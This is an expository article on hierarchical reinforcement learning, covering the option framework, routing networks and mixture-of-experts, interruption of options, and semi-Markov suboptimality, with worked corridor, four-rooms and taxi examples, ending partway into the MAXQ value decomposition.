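# Splitting sequential decisions into reusable parts by learned routing and options

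## Background: choosing which part acts, and for how long

Hierarchical reinforcement learning combines smaller, reusable behaviours into systems that act over many steps. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a numerical reward to measure success. Most such systems learn a single rule, or policy, for choosing an immediate action in each situation. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes the hierarchical alternative as a set of sub-policies, each of which controls the system for a while, and something that picks among them. Research on modular neural networks led to a similar design. In the routing networks described in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019), a learned router picks a trainable sub-network, or module, applies it to the input,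 and then picks another module for the result.

These designs differ in how they choose which part acts and how long it keeps control. Every system built from parts needs a way to choose which part acts, but many don't need to set how long it acts because they choose again at every step. Stating this difference exactly requires some mathematics, starting with the case where every choice lasts one step.

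### Choices that last one step

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the learner, or agent, observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. An action that lasts exactly one step is called a primitive action.

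In this example, a robot moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4. Moving right gives no reward until the move out of cell 4, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. Cell 1 also has a side door to a storeroom. Going through it gives an immediate reward of 1, and the later rewards from the storeroom are worth 6.

"Worth" here means expected return. The return is the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

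$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, each step of delay discounts a reward by 10%. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under a given policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy.

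A return is its first reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step on. Taking expectations of both sides gives the Bellman equation, which for the best possible policy reads

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a),$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability of landing in $s'$. In the corridor, cell 4 is worth 10, cell 3 is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and cell 2 is worth 8.1. From cell 1, moving right is worth 7.29 and the side door $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$. The best policy walks on, although the door pays sooner.

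### Learning the values, or the policy itself

Working backwards from cell 4 requires knowing the layout and the payoffs. Q-learning does without that knowledge. The agent keeps a table with an estimate for every pair of state and action, and after each step it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right].$$

The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which combines the reward just received with the table's estimate for the next state. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap to close. Suppose every entry starts at 0, $\alpha$ is 1, and the robot walks the corridor repeatedly. The first walk changes only the entry for cell 4, to 10. The second brings cell 3 to 9, the third brings cell 2 to 8.1, and the fourth brings cell 1 to 7.29. With a table and suitable step sizes, the estimates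 converge to the optimal values if the robot keeps trying every action in every state.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. A network with parameters $\theta$ outputs a probability for each action, the agent samples one, and training moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises expected return. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues explain in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that a small change in $\theta$ shifts these probabilities only slightly, whereas an arbitrarily small change in one estimate can flip the choice of a system that takes the action with the highest estimated value. Q-learning can then fail to converge even on simple problems when an approximation replaces a table of values.

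The same method can train a choice that has no derivative, which is why it matters so much for systems made of parts. There is no module one-and-a-half between module 1 and module 2, so the reward has no slope with respect to the module number. The probability $p_\theta(m)$ of picking module $m$ does vary smoothly with $\theta$, however, and so does the expected reward $J(\theta) = \sum_m p_\theta(m) R(m)$. Since $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$,

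$$\nabla J = \sum_m R(m)\, \nabla p_\theta(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(m)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(m) \right].$$

The gradient estimate uses the value of the reward $R(m)$ but not its derivative, so the reward can be discontinuous or come from a simulator whose workings are unknown. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) explains that only the probabilities must be continuous in the parameters.

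The right-hand side is an average over sampled choices, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of it. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, used this fact to build the REINFORCE algorithms. After each trial, they change $\theta$ by $\alpha (R - b) \nabla \log p_\theta(m)$, where $b$ is a baseline that does not depend on the choice just made. Williams proved that the average change is never in a direction that reduces expected reward.

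The estimates are noisy, though. Suppose module 1 gives a reward of 3 and module 2 a reward of 1, and the parameter is the probability of choosing module 1, currently 0.25. Expected reward rises at a rate of 2 as that probability grows. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate from a single sample is 12 a quarter of the time and about −1.33 otherwise, which averages 2. Subtracting a baseline of 1.5, the mean reward, from each reward changes the two estimates to 6 and 0.67, which have the same average but vary much less. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues considered using a learned value function in this way essential for rapid learning.

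Both families of methods face the problem of credit assignment: working out which earlier decisions caused a later success or failure. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) treat it as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) gives the example of chess, where the only reward comes at the end of the game but a win is not due to the final move alone. When REINFORCE has one reward for a whole episode, that reward multiplies the update for every choice in it, so the method can distinguish good choices from bad ones only by averaging over many episodes. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that hierarchy could help. For example, a researcher whose experiment has failed does better to review a few large decisions, such as the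 choice of evaluation metric, than every keystroke. Credit assignment is also an active topic in language model training, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys 69 papers on it from January 2024 to July 2026.

### Choices that last several steps

In a semi-Markov decision process (semi-MDP), each choice can last a variable number of steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, say it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, an expected discounted reward for each state-action pair, and a joint distribution of the next state and the time taken to reach it.

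Its value equation follows from cutting the return in two. Say the agent makes choice $o$ in state $s$, and the choice runs for $k$ steps and ends in $s'$. Then

$$G_t = \underbrace{R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}}_{r} \; + \; \gamma^k \left( R_{t+k+1} + \gamma R_{t+k+2} + \dots \right).$$

The first group, $r$, is the discounted reward collected while the choice was running. The bracket is the return from $s'$ onwards, and its expectation is $V(s')$. So

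$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r + \gamma^k V(s') \right],$$

or simply $Q = r + \gamma^k V$ when the outcome is certain. Setting $k = 1$ recovers the ordinary Bellman equation.

The robot can now select "walk to cell 4" as a single choice. The walk takes three steps, earns nothing on the way and ends in a state worth 10, so its value is $0 + 0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$, the same as when the robot chose each step separately. The side door takes one step, earns 1 and leads to a state worth 6, so its value is $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$, which makes the walk the better choice. The exponent keeps the comparison fair by discounting the walk once for each step. Discounting it only once in total would give it a value of 9, and a learner with that error would come to favour long courses of action for no good reason. With the right exponent, the door becomes the better choice as soon as the walk takes five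 steps, when the walk's value drops to 5.90.

If the duration $k$ is random, the expected discount is the average of $\gamma^k$, which generally differs from $\gamma$ raised to the average $k$. For example, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a walk ends with a reward of 10. If the walk takes one step half the time and five steps the other half, it is worth 7.45. Using its average duration of three steps would give 7.29.

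Q-learning still works if it uses $\gamma^k$ in place of $\gamma$ and updates once each time a choice ends. In the corridor, this halves the number of walks needed, from four to two. On the first walk the agent learns that cell 4 is worth 10, and on the second it sets the value of "walk to cell 4" to 7.29. In a corridor of a hundred cells, two walks would still be enough if a single choice ran to the last cell, while learning by single steps would take a hundred walks.

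Adding longer choices does not raise the best value that the agent can reach. Sutton and colleagues note that primitive actions alone can ultimately do just as well, and that an agent with only the longer choices may do worse. Longer choices can offer speed, but Klissarov and colleagues warn that an agent that must discover a problem's structure for itself can need more samples and computation than it would to solve the problem directly. They expect the effort to be worthwhile when the agent can reuse the results over many tasks, or when existing data or pretrained models supply some of the structure.

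### Hard routing, soft routing and commitment

The corridor robot had one body of code and a few ways to use it, but in a modular network the choice is which code to use. A router gives each module a score, and *Modular Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, distinguishes two main ways to use the scores. In hard routing, each score is 0 or 1, and only the modules with a 1 run. In soft routing, the scores are fractions that sum to 1, every module runs, and the output is the weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_j f_j(x)$. Suppose three modules would output 2, 5 and 11 for some input, and the router weights them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Soft routing outputs 3.8, while hard routing to the highest-weighted module outputs 2 without running the other two.

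Soft routing is easier to train than hard routing because the output changes smoothly with the weights, so ordinary gradient descent applies. However, every module runs on every input, and every update affects all of them. Rosenbaum and colleagues object that tasks then continue to interfere with one another, which hard routing can limit by keeping their modules separate. With hard routing, a small change to the router usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the gradient is zero. One standard remedy is the policy gradient, which treats the router as the policy, the module number as the action and the negative of the training loss as the reward. Another replaces the hard choice with a smooth random approximation during training, which gives biased but less noisy gradients. Hard routers are also prone to collapse, where the router sends every input to the same module.

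Mixture-of-experts layers, which most current language models use, sit between hard and soft routing. The router picks the top few of many sub-networks, called experts, and mixes their outputs with rescaled weights. For the three modules above, the top two would get weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and the output would be 3. Running only the chosen experts reduces computation. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, may use only 5.1 billion of them at a time.

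Whether hard, soft or in between, a router of this kind selects only which part acts, not for how long. Shen and Henderson measured how often the selection changes. They had three open-weight models generate 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of 100 prompts in ten categories, and recorded the active experts in every layer. On average, the set of active experts changed at between 94 and 100 per cent of tokens, depending on the model and the category. These changes do no harm while all the experts fit in fast memory, but otherwise a change can mean waiting for weights to load from slower storage.

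The main device of hierarchical reinforcement learning is the option, a sub-policy with its own stopping rule. A higher-level policy chooses which option runs, and the stopping rule determines for how long. Rosenbaum and colleagues identify the stopping rule as the difference between option models and their own routing networks, and they study routing at every step because it avoids the complication of duration. A step in their networks can also be another round of processing on the same input, with no time passing in the outside world.

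There is no general rule for how long a part should keep control. Klissarov and colleagues describe a tradeoff between computation and responsiveness. When a part keeps control for many steps, the system uses less computation on choosing, but it may continue a behaviour that no longer fits the situation.

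## The four-rooms gridworld: options defined, planned with and interrupted

In 1999, Sutton and colleagues gave the standard definition of an option, a triple $\langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states where the agent may start the option. The policy $\pi$ selects actions while the option runs. The termination condition $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option stops on reaching state $s$. Their example is an option for opening a door. It can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops once the door is open.

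In call-and-return execution, the agent uses a policy over options, written $\mu$, to pick one of the options available in the current state. It then follows that option's policy, and after each step the option stops with probability $\beta$. The agent uses $\mu$ to choose again only after the option has stopped. A primitive action is also an option, one that can start wherever the action is available and has $\beta = 1$ everywhere, so the agent can use $\mu$ to choose between single steps and long behaviours.

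A Markov option's decisions depend only on the current state, so it can't time out, because the state does not record how long the option has been running. A semi-Markov option can time out, because its decisions may depend on everything that has happened since it started, though on nothing earlier. Even when every option is Markov, the sequence of primitive actions generally isn't, because the next action also depends on which option is running. For example, a robot arm may pass through the same position while picking up an object and putting it down, but its next movement depends on which of the two it is doing.

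The definition is still used in recent work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses the same triple, while *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) simplifies it by dropping the initiation set and letting every option start in any state.

### Why an MDP with options is a semi-MDP

Sutton and colleagues state the link to semi-MDPs as a theorem. For any MDP and any fixed set of options defined on it, the process of choosing only among those options and running each one until it stops is a semi-MDP.

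The proof consists of identifying the four components of a semi-MDP. The states are those of the MDP, and the actions are the options. The expected rewards and the joint distribution of end state and duration follow from the MDP's dynamics and the option's $\pi$ and $\beta$. They depend only on the option and the state where it starts, because the MDP is Markov and the option's behaviour does not depend on anything that happened before it started. If it did, the expected rewards and joint distribution could differ between occasions when the same option started in the same state, and the proof would fail.

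By the theorem, existing semi-MDP methods and their convergence proofs apply to options. Semi-MDP theory treats each action as indivisible, but an option consists of steps in an MDP that the agent can observe and change. Interruption and intra-option learning, described below, both depend on access to these steps.

To plan with an option, the agent needs a model of what the option does. The model has a reward part and a state-prediction part:

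$$r_o(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k} \right], \qquad p_o(s,s') = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(s', k),$$

where $\Pr(s',k)$ is the probability that option $o$, started in $s$, stops in $s'$ after exactly $k$ steps. Sutton and colleagues call this a multi-time model, because it combines outcomes that arrive at different times. With it, the value of an option takes the same form as the value of an action:

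$$Q(s,o) = r_o(s) + \sum_{s'} p_o(s,s')\, V(s').$$

The duration $k$ no longer appears in the equation because $p_o$ already includes the discount. Suppose an option for leaving a room reaches the intended doorway after two steps with probability 0.5 and after four steps with probability 0.3, and reaches another doorway after three steps with probability 0.2. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the entries for the two doorways are $0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.3 \times 0.656 = 0.602$ and $0.2 \times 0.729 = 0.146$. They sum to 0.748 rather than 1 because of discounting. If the doorways have values 10 and 5 and there is no reward on the way, the option's value is 6.75.

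### Planning room by room

The paper's main test environment is a gridworld of four rooms. Each room has two hallway cells leading out of it, and each hallway connects two neighbouring rooms. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. If the move would take it into a wall, it stays where it is.

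Sutton and colleagues wrote eight hallway options by hand, two per room. Each takes the agent from any cell in its room to one of the room's two hallways by a shortest path, while minimising the chance of entering the other hallway. The option stops as soon as the agent leaves the room. Its initiation set contains the room's cells and the non-target hallway, so an agent arriving through one hallway can go directly to the other. They also supplied an accurate model of each option, so the planning results don't include the work needed to obtain the options and models.

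The planning method is synchronous value iteration. It starts from a guess at the value of every state, then repeatedly replaces all the guesses at once:

$$V_i(s) = \max_{o} \left[ r_o(s) + \sum_{s'} p_o(s,s')\, V_{i-1}(s') \right].$$

In the first experiment, the goal was one of the hallways. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, all other rewards were 0, and every other state's value started at 0. With primitive actions, the region of accurate values grew by one cell in each iteration, so after two iterations most states still had a value of 0. With the hallway options alone, the first iteration gave accurate values to every state in the rooms next to the goal, and the second did the same for all the remaining states. By then the planner had a complete and optimal policy. Each iteration also took less computation than with primitive actions, because the planner considered two options in each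 state instead of four actions, and each option had two possible outcomes instead of four.

This task suited the options unusually well because the goal was a place where some of them stop. Sutton and colleagues then moved the goal to the middle of a room. Hallway options take the agent only to hallways, so planning with them alone could never completely solve the task. Planning with both primitive actions and hallway options worked. For the first two iterations, the primitive actions spread accurate values one cell at a time until they reached the first hallway. The options then spread them room by room, and by the fourth iteration the values were close to correct everywhere.

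If the models of the options are correct, following a plan made only from options yields the value that the planner computed, even when the plan falls short of the best one. This is called the value achievement property. Planners that simplify the problem by merging states generally lack this guarantee, even with correct models.

### When extra options slow planning

Adding options can also make planning slower. If the initial values are all at least as high as the true optimal values, value iteration needs at least as many iterations with added options as without them, a result Sutton and colleagues cite from *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues, 1998).

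This happens because the update takes a maximum over the available choices, and adding choices can raise that maximum but never lower it. A higher maximum brings values that start too low closer to the truth, but values that start too high have to come down, and extra choices can only slow their fall.

The corridor from the previous section, without its side door, shows both cases. If every guess starts at 0, the option "walk to cell 4" cuts the iterations needed from four to two, as it cut the number of walks in Q-learning. If every guess starts at 10, single steps bring cell 1 down to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29. The option has the correct value of 7.29 from the first iteration, but the update takes the maximum, so it uses the inflated value of a single step instead. Planning takes three iterations with or without the option, and each iteration takes more computation with it. The rooms experiments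 started from values of 0, which is the favourable case.

Replacing the primitive actions avoids the longer list of choices, but the best available policy may then be worse. Hauskrecht and colleagues accept that risk to get a much smaller problem. They divide the states into regions, allow only behaviours that run until the agent leaves a region, and make decisions only at states on the boundaries between regions. In a four-room map, the planner then considers only cells around the doorways. They note that producing good behaviours for every region can take more computation than solving the original problem once, so the main benefit comes from reusing them on related problems.

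*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that learning with a hierarchy can be worse than with a flat baseline if the subgoals are bad, the termination conditions are unstable, or the low-level skills do not reliably carry out commands.

### Learning which option to choose

An agent without models can learn the values of its options with the version of Q-learning from the previous section that updates once each time a choice ends. Applied to options, it is known as SMDP Q-learning:

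$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o) \right],$$

where the option ran for $k$ steps, earned the discounted reward $r$ and stopped in $s'$. Under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning, the estimates converge to the best values that the given set of options allows.

Sutton and colleagues ran this method in the rooms with primitive actions only, with hallway options only, and with both. Each episode started in the upper-left corner, and the agent chose at random 10% of the time. For both goal positions, the agent reached the goal much sooner when it had hallway options, even in the first episode. It had learned nothing at that point, so the advantage must have come from how it explored. Random choices among hallway options take an agent from room to room, while random single steps tend to keep it in one area.

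With the goal in a hallway, the advantage lasted throughout the experiment. With the goal inside a room, the agent that had only hallway options ended up performing worse than the other two. The best it could do was run back and forth between hallways until a noisy move landed it on the goal. Having both options and primitive actions still helped, but less than before, because the agent had to learn the last few single steps anyway. Options can therefore speed up early learning but limit the final result if the agent doesn't also have the primitive actions.

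### Interrupting an option

Under call-and-return execution, the agent follows an option until the option stops. But an agent that has learned or computed $Q$ can reconsider at every step with almost no extra computation. While running option $o$ in state $s$, it can compare the value of continuing, $Q^\mu(s,o)$, with the value of choosing again, $V^\mu(s)$, where the superscript means that the agent follows $\mu$ for all later choices. If choosing again is worth more, the agent can interrupt the option.

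The interruption theorem guarantees that this does no harm. It applies to any MDP, any set of options and any Markov policy $\mu$ over them. Suppose the options are changed so that they also stop in some or all of the situations where $Q^\mu(s,o) < V^\mu(s)$, and a new policy $\mu'$ makes the same choices as $\mu$ but with the changed options. Then $V^{\mu'}(s) \geq V^\mu(s)$ in every state, with strict inequality wherever the agent has some chance of reaching an interruption.

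The proof begins by changing only the first option. Suppose the agent runs one option with interruption allowed, then goes back to the original policy for good. The possible runs fall into two groups. Runs that never meet an interruption are exactly as likely, and worth exactly as much, as before. In runs that do meet one, the agent gives up the value of continuing in exchange for the value of choosing afresh, which is larger by the definition of an interruption. So for every state

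$$\sum_{o} \mu(s,o) \left[ r_{o'}(s) + \sum_{s'} p_{o'}(s,s')\, V^\mu(s') \right] \geq V^\mu(s),$$

where $o'$ is the interruptible version of $o$. For example, suppose that with probability one half the agent is in a state after three steps where continuing is worth 5 and choosing afresh is worth 6. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the interruption adds $0.5 \times 0.729 \times 1 = 0.36$ to the value at the start.

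The second part of the proof applies the same inequality repeatedly. The left-hand side still contains $V^\mu(s')$, the value of following the original policy after the first option. Allowing interruption in the second option cannot lower that value, and neither can allowing it in the third. In the limit, every option is interruptible and the left-hand side becomes $V^{\mu'}(s)$.

Sutton and colleagues illustrate the gain from interruption with a navigation task on a continuous plane. The agent moves 0.01 units per step in any direction and has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. Its only options are seven controllers, each of which heads straight for one landmark and works only within a certain distance of it. Running each option to its end takes the agent from landmark to landmark in 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turns towards the next landmark before reaching the current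 one, which shortens the route to 474 steps. The best possible route in primitive actions takes 425 steps, so interruption removes 126 of the 175 excess steps without any new planning.

In the other example, the agent has to move a mass along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the mass to rest at 1. The other can start anywhere beyond 0.5 and brings it to rest at 2. An option stops only when position and velocity are both within 0.0001 of their targets. Under call-and-return execution, the mass has to nearly stop at 1 before speeding up again, and the task takes over 200 steps. With interruption, the agent switches to the second option on the way to 1, without braking, and the task takes 121 steps.

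The theorem first appeared a year earlier, with a larger application, in *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions* (Sutton, Singh and colleagues, 1998). They planned flights for an aircraft that earns rewards by observing sites under clear skies, where the weather at each site changes at random, and that must return to base before its fuel runs out. With primitive actions, the problem has about 24.3 billion combinations of state and action, too many for ordinary dynamic programming. With options that fly to each site or back to base, it has 874,800 elements, few enough to solve exactly. Over 100 simulated missions, the policy with interruption earned significantly more than the same policy under call-and-return execution. The call-and-return version in turn beat a planner that searched for the best tour under the current weather and replanned whenever the weather changed.

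An agent could go further and choose again at every step, so that no option runs for more than one step at a time. The options would still be useful, because the agent needs their values to make each choice and may be able to compute them much faster than the values of primitive actions.

### Learning from inside an option

SMDP Q-learning updates the value of one option at a time, and only when that option stops, so an option that runs for fifty steps produces one update. Intra-option learning updates after every step, for every option that would have taken the same action.

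After the agent takes an action in $s_t$, receives $R_{t+1}$ and arrives in $s_{t+1}$, one-step intra-option Q-learning updates every such option $o$:

$$Q(s_t,o) \leftarrow Q(s_t,o) + \alpha \left[ R_{t+1} + \gamma\, U(s_{t+1},o) - Q(s_t,o) \right],$$

$$U(s,o) = (1 - \beta(s))\, Q(s,o) + \beta(s) \max_{o'} Q(s,o').$$

$U$ is the value of arriving in state $s$ with option $o$ running. With probability $1 - \beta(s)$ the option continues, and the agent gets the value of continuing. Otherwise the option stops, and the agent gets the value of its best next choice.

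In the corridor, a walk from cell 1 to cell 4 gives SMDP Q-learning one training example for "walk to cell 4", starting from cell 1. Intra-option learning gets three, one for each cell the robot leaves. If the robot also has an option "walk to cell 3", the first two steps train that option too, although the robot never selected it.

In *Intra-Option Learning about Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Precup and Singh tested an agent in the four rooms that chose primitive actions at random and never selected a hallway option. SMDP methods could have learned nothing about the hallway options from this behavior, but with intra-option learning the estimated values of all eight approached the correct ones over 10,000 trials. In another experiment, the agent could select the options, and the paper compared intra-option learning with SMDP Q-learning and with macro Q-learning, a variant that also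 updates the values of the primitive actions taken while an option runs. The intra-option method converged fastest, both in the accuracy of its values and in the reward the agent earned.

The same idea works for learning the models used in planning. In their 1999 experiments, Sutton and colleagues learned the models of the hallway options significantly faster with intra-option updates than by waiting for each option to stop before updating.

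The method requires Markov options. If an option's behaviour depends on how long it has been running, the middle of a run is not equivalent to a fresh start, so the agent has to run the option to its end to evaluate it. The convergence proof also requires deterministic option policies and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. People wrote the options in advance for all of these experiments. The paper shows how an agent can learn an option's policy from a given subgoal, such as reaching a particular hallway, but leaves open where the subgoals should come from.

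### Splitting the cost of commitment in two

Interruption improves an agent that learned its values under call-and-return execution. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, show that it can recover only part of the performance lost by committing to subtasks. Some of this loss, called execution suboptimality, comes from running each subtask to its end when the agent is in use. The rest, called policy suboptimality, arises because the agent learned during training which subtask is best assuming it would always run subtasks to their end.

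Their gridworld separates the two. The open cells form a ring around an obstacle, and the agent gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal, which is 12 steps away by the left side and 14 by the right. The upper level sets a subgoal exactly five steps away, so it has two choices from any cell, one in each direction. The lower level walks to the subgoal by the shortest path. Two corners of the ring have random effects. Entering the left corner gives the agent a 50% chance of jumping two cells further towards the goal, and entering the right corner gives it a 50% chance of jumping to the far end of the right side, five steps from the goal.

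An agent that runs every subtask to its end does best by going left, for a return of −12. On the left route, its first subgoal is one cell past the corner. If the agent jumps, it overshoots the subgoal and has to walk back one cell, so it takes 12 steps whether or not it jumps. On the right route, its first subgoal is four cells past the corner. If the agent jumps, it lands four cells beyond the subgoal and has to walk back, so it takes 14 steps either way.

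When the same trained agent can choose a new subgoal at every step, it still goes left, but after a jump it continues towards the goal and finishes in 10 steps. Half the time it does not jump and takes 12 steps, so its expected return is −11.

An agent trained to choose at every step instead takes one step to the right corner. If it jumps, it walks the remaining five steps to the goal. If not, it steps out of the corner and back in, which takes two steps, and gets another 50% chance. It spends an average of two steps on these retries, for a total of $1 + 2 + 5 = 8$ steps and a return of −8. If this policy has to run each subtask to its end, however, it takes the right side in 14 steps.

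| Policy | Runs subtasks to their end | Chooses at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Best for running subtasks to their end | −12 | −11 |
| Best for choosing at every step | −14 | −8 |

Moving from −12 to −11 removes the execution suboptimality, and moving from −11 to −8 removes the policy suboptimality. The interruption theorem covers only the first improvement, and the second is three times as large in this example. Under commitment, the right side looked two steps worse than the left, so reconsidering with those values would never have led the agent to try it.

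### When choosing at every step can hurt

Liu and Jing prove that, with two levels, the returns that are −8, −11, −12 and −14 here always rank in that order from best to worst, though ties are possible. The proof assumes bounded rewards and a minimum probability that the task ends at each step. The first and third inequalities hold because each policy is at least as good as the other under the execution it was optimised for. The middle inequality, that a policy optimised for commitment does at least as well when it chooses at every step, needs a further condition in deeper hierarchies.

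Liu and Jing call this condition task-subtree compatibility. It requires that either the hierarchy has only two levels or the top task can directly call every subtask that any lower task can call. With two levels, the top level can always choose the running option again if it is still the best, so reconsidering does no harm.

This guarantee no longer holds once a strictly layered hierarchy, in which each level calls only the level immediately below, has three levels of tasks. Suppose a middle task has started a skill that is worth 10 to the top task if it continues. The top task can call only middle tasks, each of which picks a skill to suit its own reward. If the two available middle tasks would now start skills worth 6 and 4 to the top task, choosing again lowers the value from 10 to 6. Liu and Jing give a counterexample of this kind.

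The result also requires the policy to be optimal for the way it originally ran. A half-trained upper level may replace a good option with a bad one, and choosing at every step gives it more chances to do so. The interruption theorem of Sutton and colleagues doesn't require an optimal policy, because the agent switches only where switching has the higher value, but it does require those values to be accurate.

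### Training for one kind of execution and deploying another

Liu and Jing argue against choosing a subtask at every step during training, even if doing so works better in use. Long runs of a single subtask help the agent explore and give each subtask complete trajectories to learn from. Frequent switching breaks up those trajectories, so a subtask has to learn from actions chosen by other subtasks. They therefore separate three design choices: how the agent behaves while collecting data, which kind of execution its value updates assume, and how it runs after training.

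Their one-stage method collects data under call-and-return execution but trains the upper level with the update target

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{o} Q(s_{t+1}, o),$$

which assumes a free choice at the next step. This is the intra-option target above with $\beta$ set to 1. Their two-stage method first trains everything under call-and-return execution, then freezes the options and retrains the upper level while it chooses at every step.

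They tested both methods in a version of the four rooms, using the option-critic, an algorithm that learns the options from reward. In one set of environments, the agent slips to a random neighbouring cell with probability $p$. In the other, it teleports to a random free cell with probability $p$, and may slip when it does not teleport. Each set used three values of $p$ with either four or eight options, for twelve settings in total. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal for $p = 1/3$, over ten trained policies.

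| Setting | Ordinary training, options run to their end | Ordinary training, chooses at every step | One-stage method | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, 4 options | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 | 34.0 |
| Slips, 8 options | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 | 18.0 |
| Teleports, 4 options | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 | 104.9 |
| Teleports, 8 options | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 | 69.6 |

Letting an ordinarily trained agent choose at every step reduced the average in all twelve settings, by between 6% and 28%. The one-stage method reduced it by a further 10% to 61%. The trained policies varied widely, especially with four options. In the first row, the ordinarily trained policies that chose at every step averaged 41.8 steps with a standard deviation of 35, so a few poor policies may account for much of that gap. Agents that chose at every step from the start of training did worse than the others in the two settings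 whose learning curves Liu and Jing compare in detail.

In the teleport environments, the one-stage method saved more steps as the probability of a teleport increased. With four options, the savings rose from 18.6 to 37.4 to 48.5 steps. This fits the gridworld example, where committing to a subtask was a disadvantage only when a random jump had made the subtask obsolete. With slips, the savings did not rise steadily.

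Results on simulated robots follow a similar pattern. Liu and Jing took agents trained with hierarchical actor-critic (HAC), a method in which the upper level sets target positions for the lower level, and changed only how they ran after training. In one version of an ant-robot navigation task, the robot had a 10% chance of being randomly displaced every ten steps. Choosing a new target at every step raised the success rate on this version from 49.1% to 72.1%. In one recorded run without this change, the displaced ant stayed in place for 13 steps, apparently because the lower level could not act effectively on a target that was now far away. On three tasks without random displacements, the gains were only two to three percentage points.

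The gains were also small in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. Liu and Jing continued training from shared checkpoints, either with learned stopping rules or with a new choice of option at every step. Choosing at every step raised the average return from 2,257 to 2,269 with two options and from 2,111 to 2,268 with eight. The standard deviations between runs were 500 to 700. Liu and Jing caution that other algorithms may do worse after switching to a new choice at every step, particularly when the upper level has not finished learning. For those cases they recommend learning when to interrupt.

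## The taxi task: decompositions written by a designer

The hallway options in the four rooms came with complete policies. A designer can instead supply only the subtasks and the condition for finishing each one, and leave the agent to learn how to carry them out. Dietterich (2000) developed a method that works this way, MAXQ, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* and explained it with a small taxi problem.

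The taxi drives on a 5-by-5 grid with some internal walls. Four squares are marked red, green, blue and yellow. A passenger waits at one of these squares and wants to go to one of them, possibly the same one. The taxi has six primitive actions: four moves, a pickup and a putdown. Each action gives a reward of −1, an illegal pickup or putdown gives −10, and a successful delivery adds 20 and ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted ($\gamma = 1$).

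In Dietterich's task graph, Root is the whole task and can call two subtasks, Get and Put. Get can call the subtask Navigate or the pickup action, and Put can call Navigate or the putdown action. Navigate takes a target square as a parameter and can call only the four moves. Because Get and Put share Navigate, whatever the taxi learns about driving to the red square while fetching passengers also helps it deliver them there.

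For each subtask, the designer specifies which actions or other subtasks it can call, a test for whether it is finished, and a pseudo-reward. The pseudo-reward is an extra reward for ending the subtask in a desirable state, and it is used only during learning. Once the agent has learned a policy for the subtask, the two together form an option whose stopping probability is 1 in finished states and 0 everywhere else.

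### Splitting the value of an action

Suppose the agent is working on subtask $i$ in state $s$ and calls $a$, which runs for $N$ steps and ends in $s'$. The reward from now until $i$ is finished has two parts. The first is the reward collected while $a$ runs, whose expectation is $V(a,s)$, the value of $a$ as a task in its own right. The second is the reward for finishing $i$ afterwards, which Dietterich calls the completion function, $C(i,s,a)$. So

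$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a), \qquad C(i,s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \gamma^N V(i,s') \right].$$

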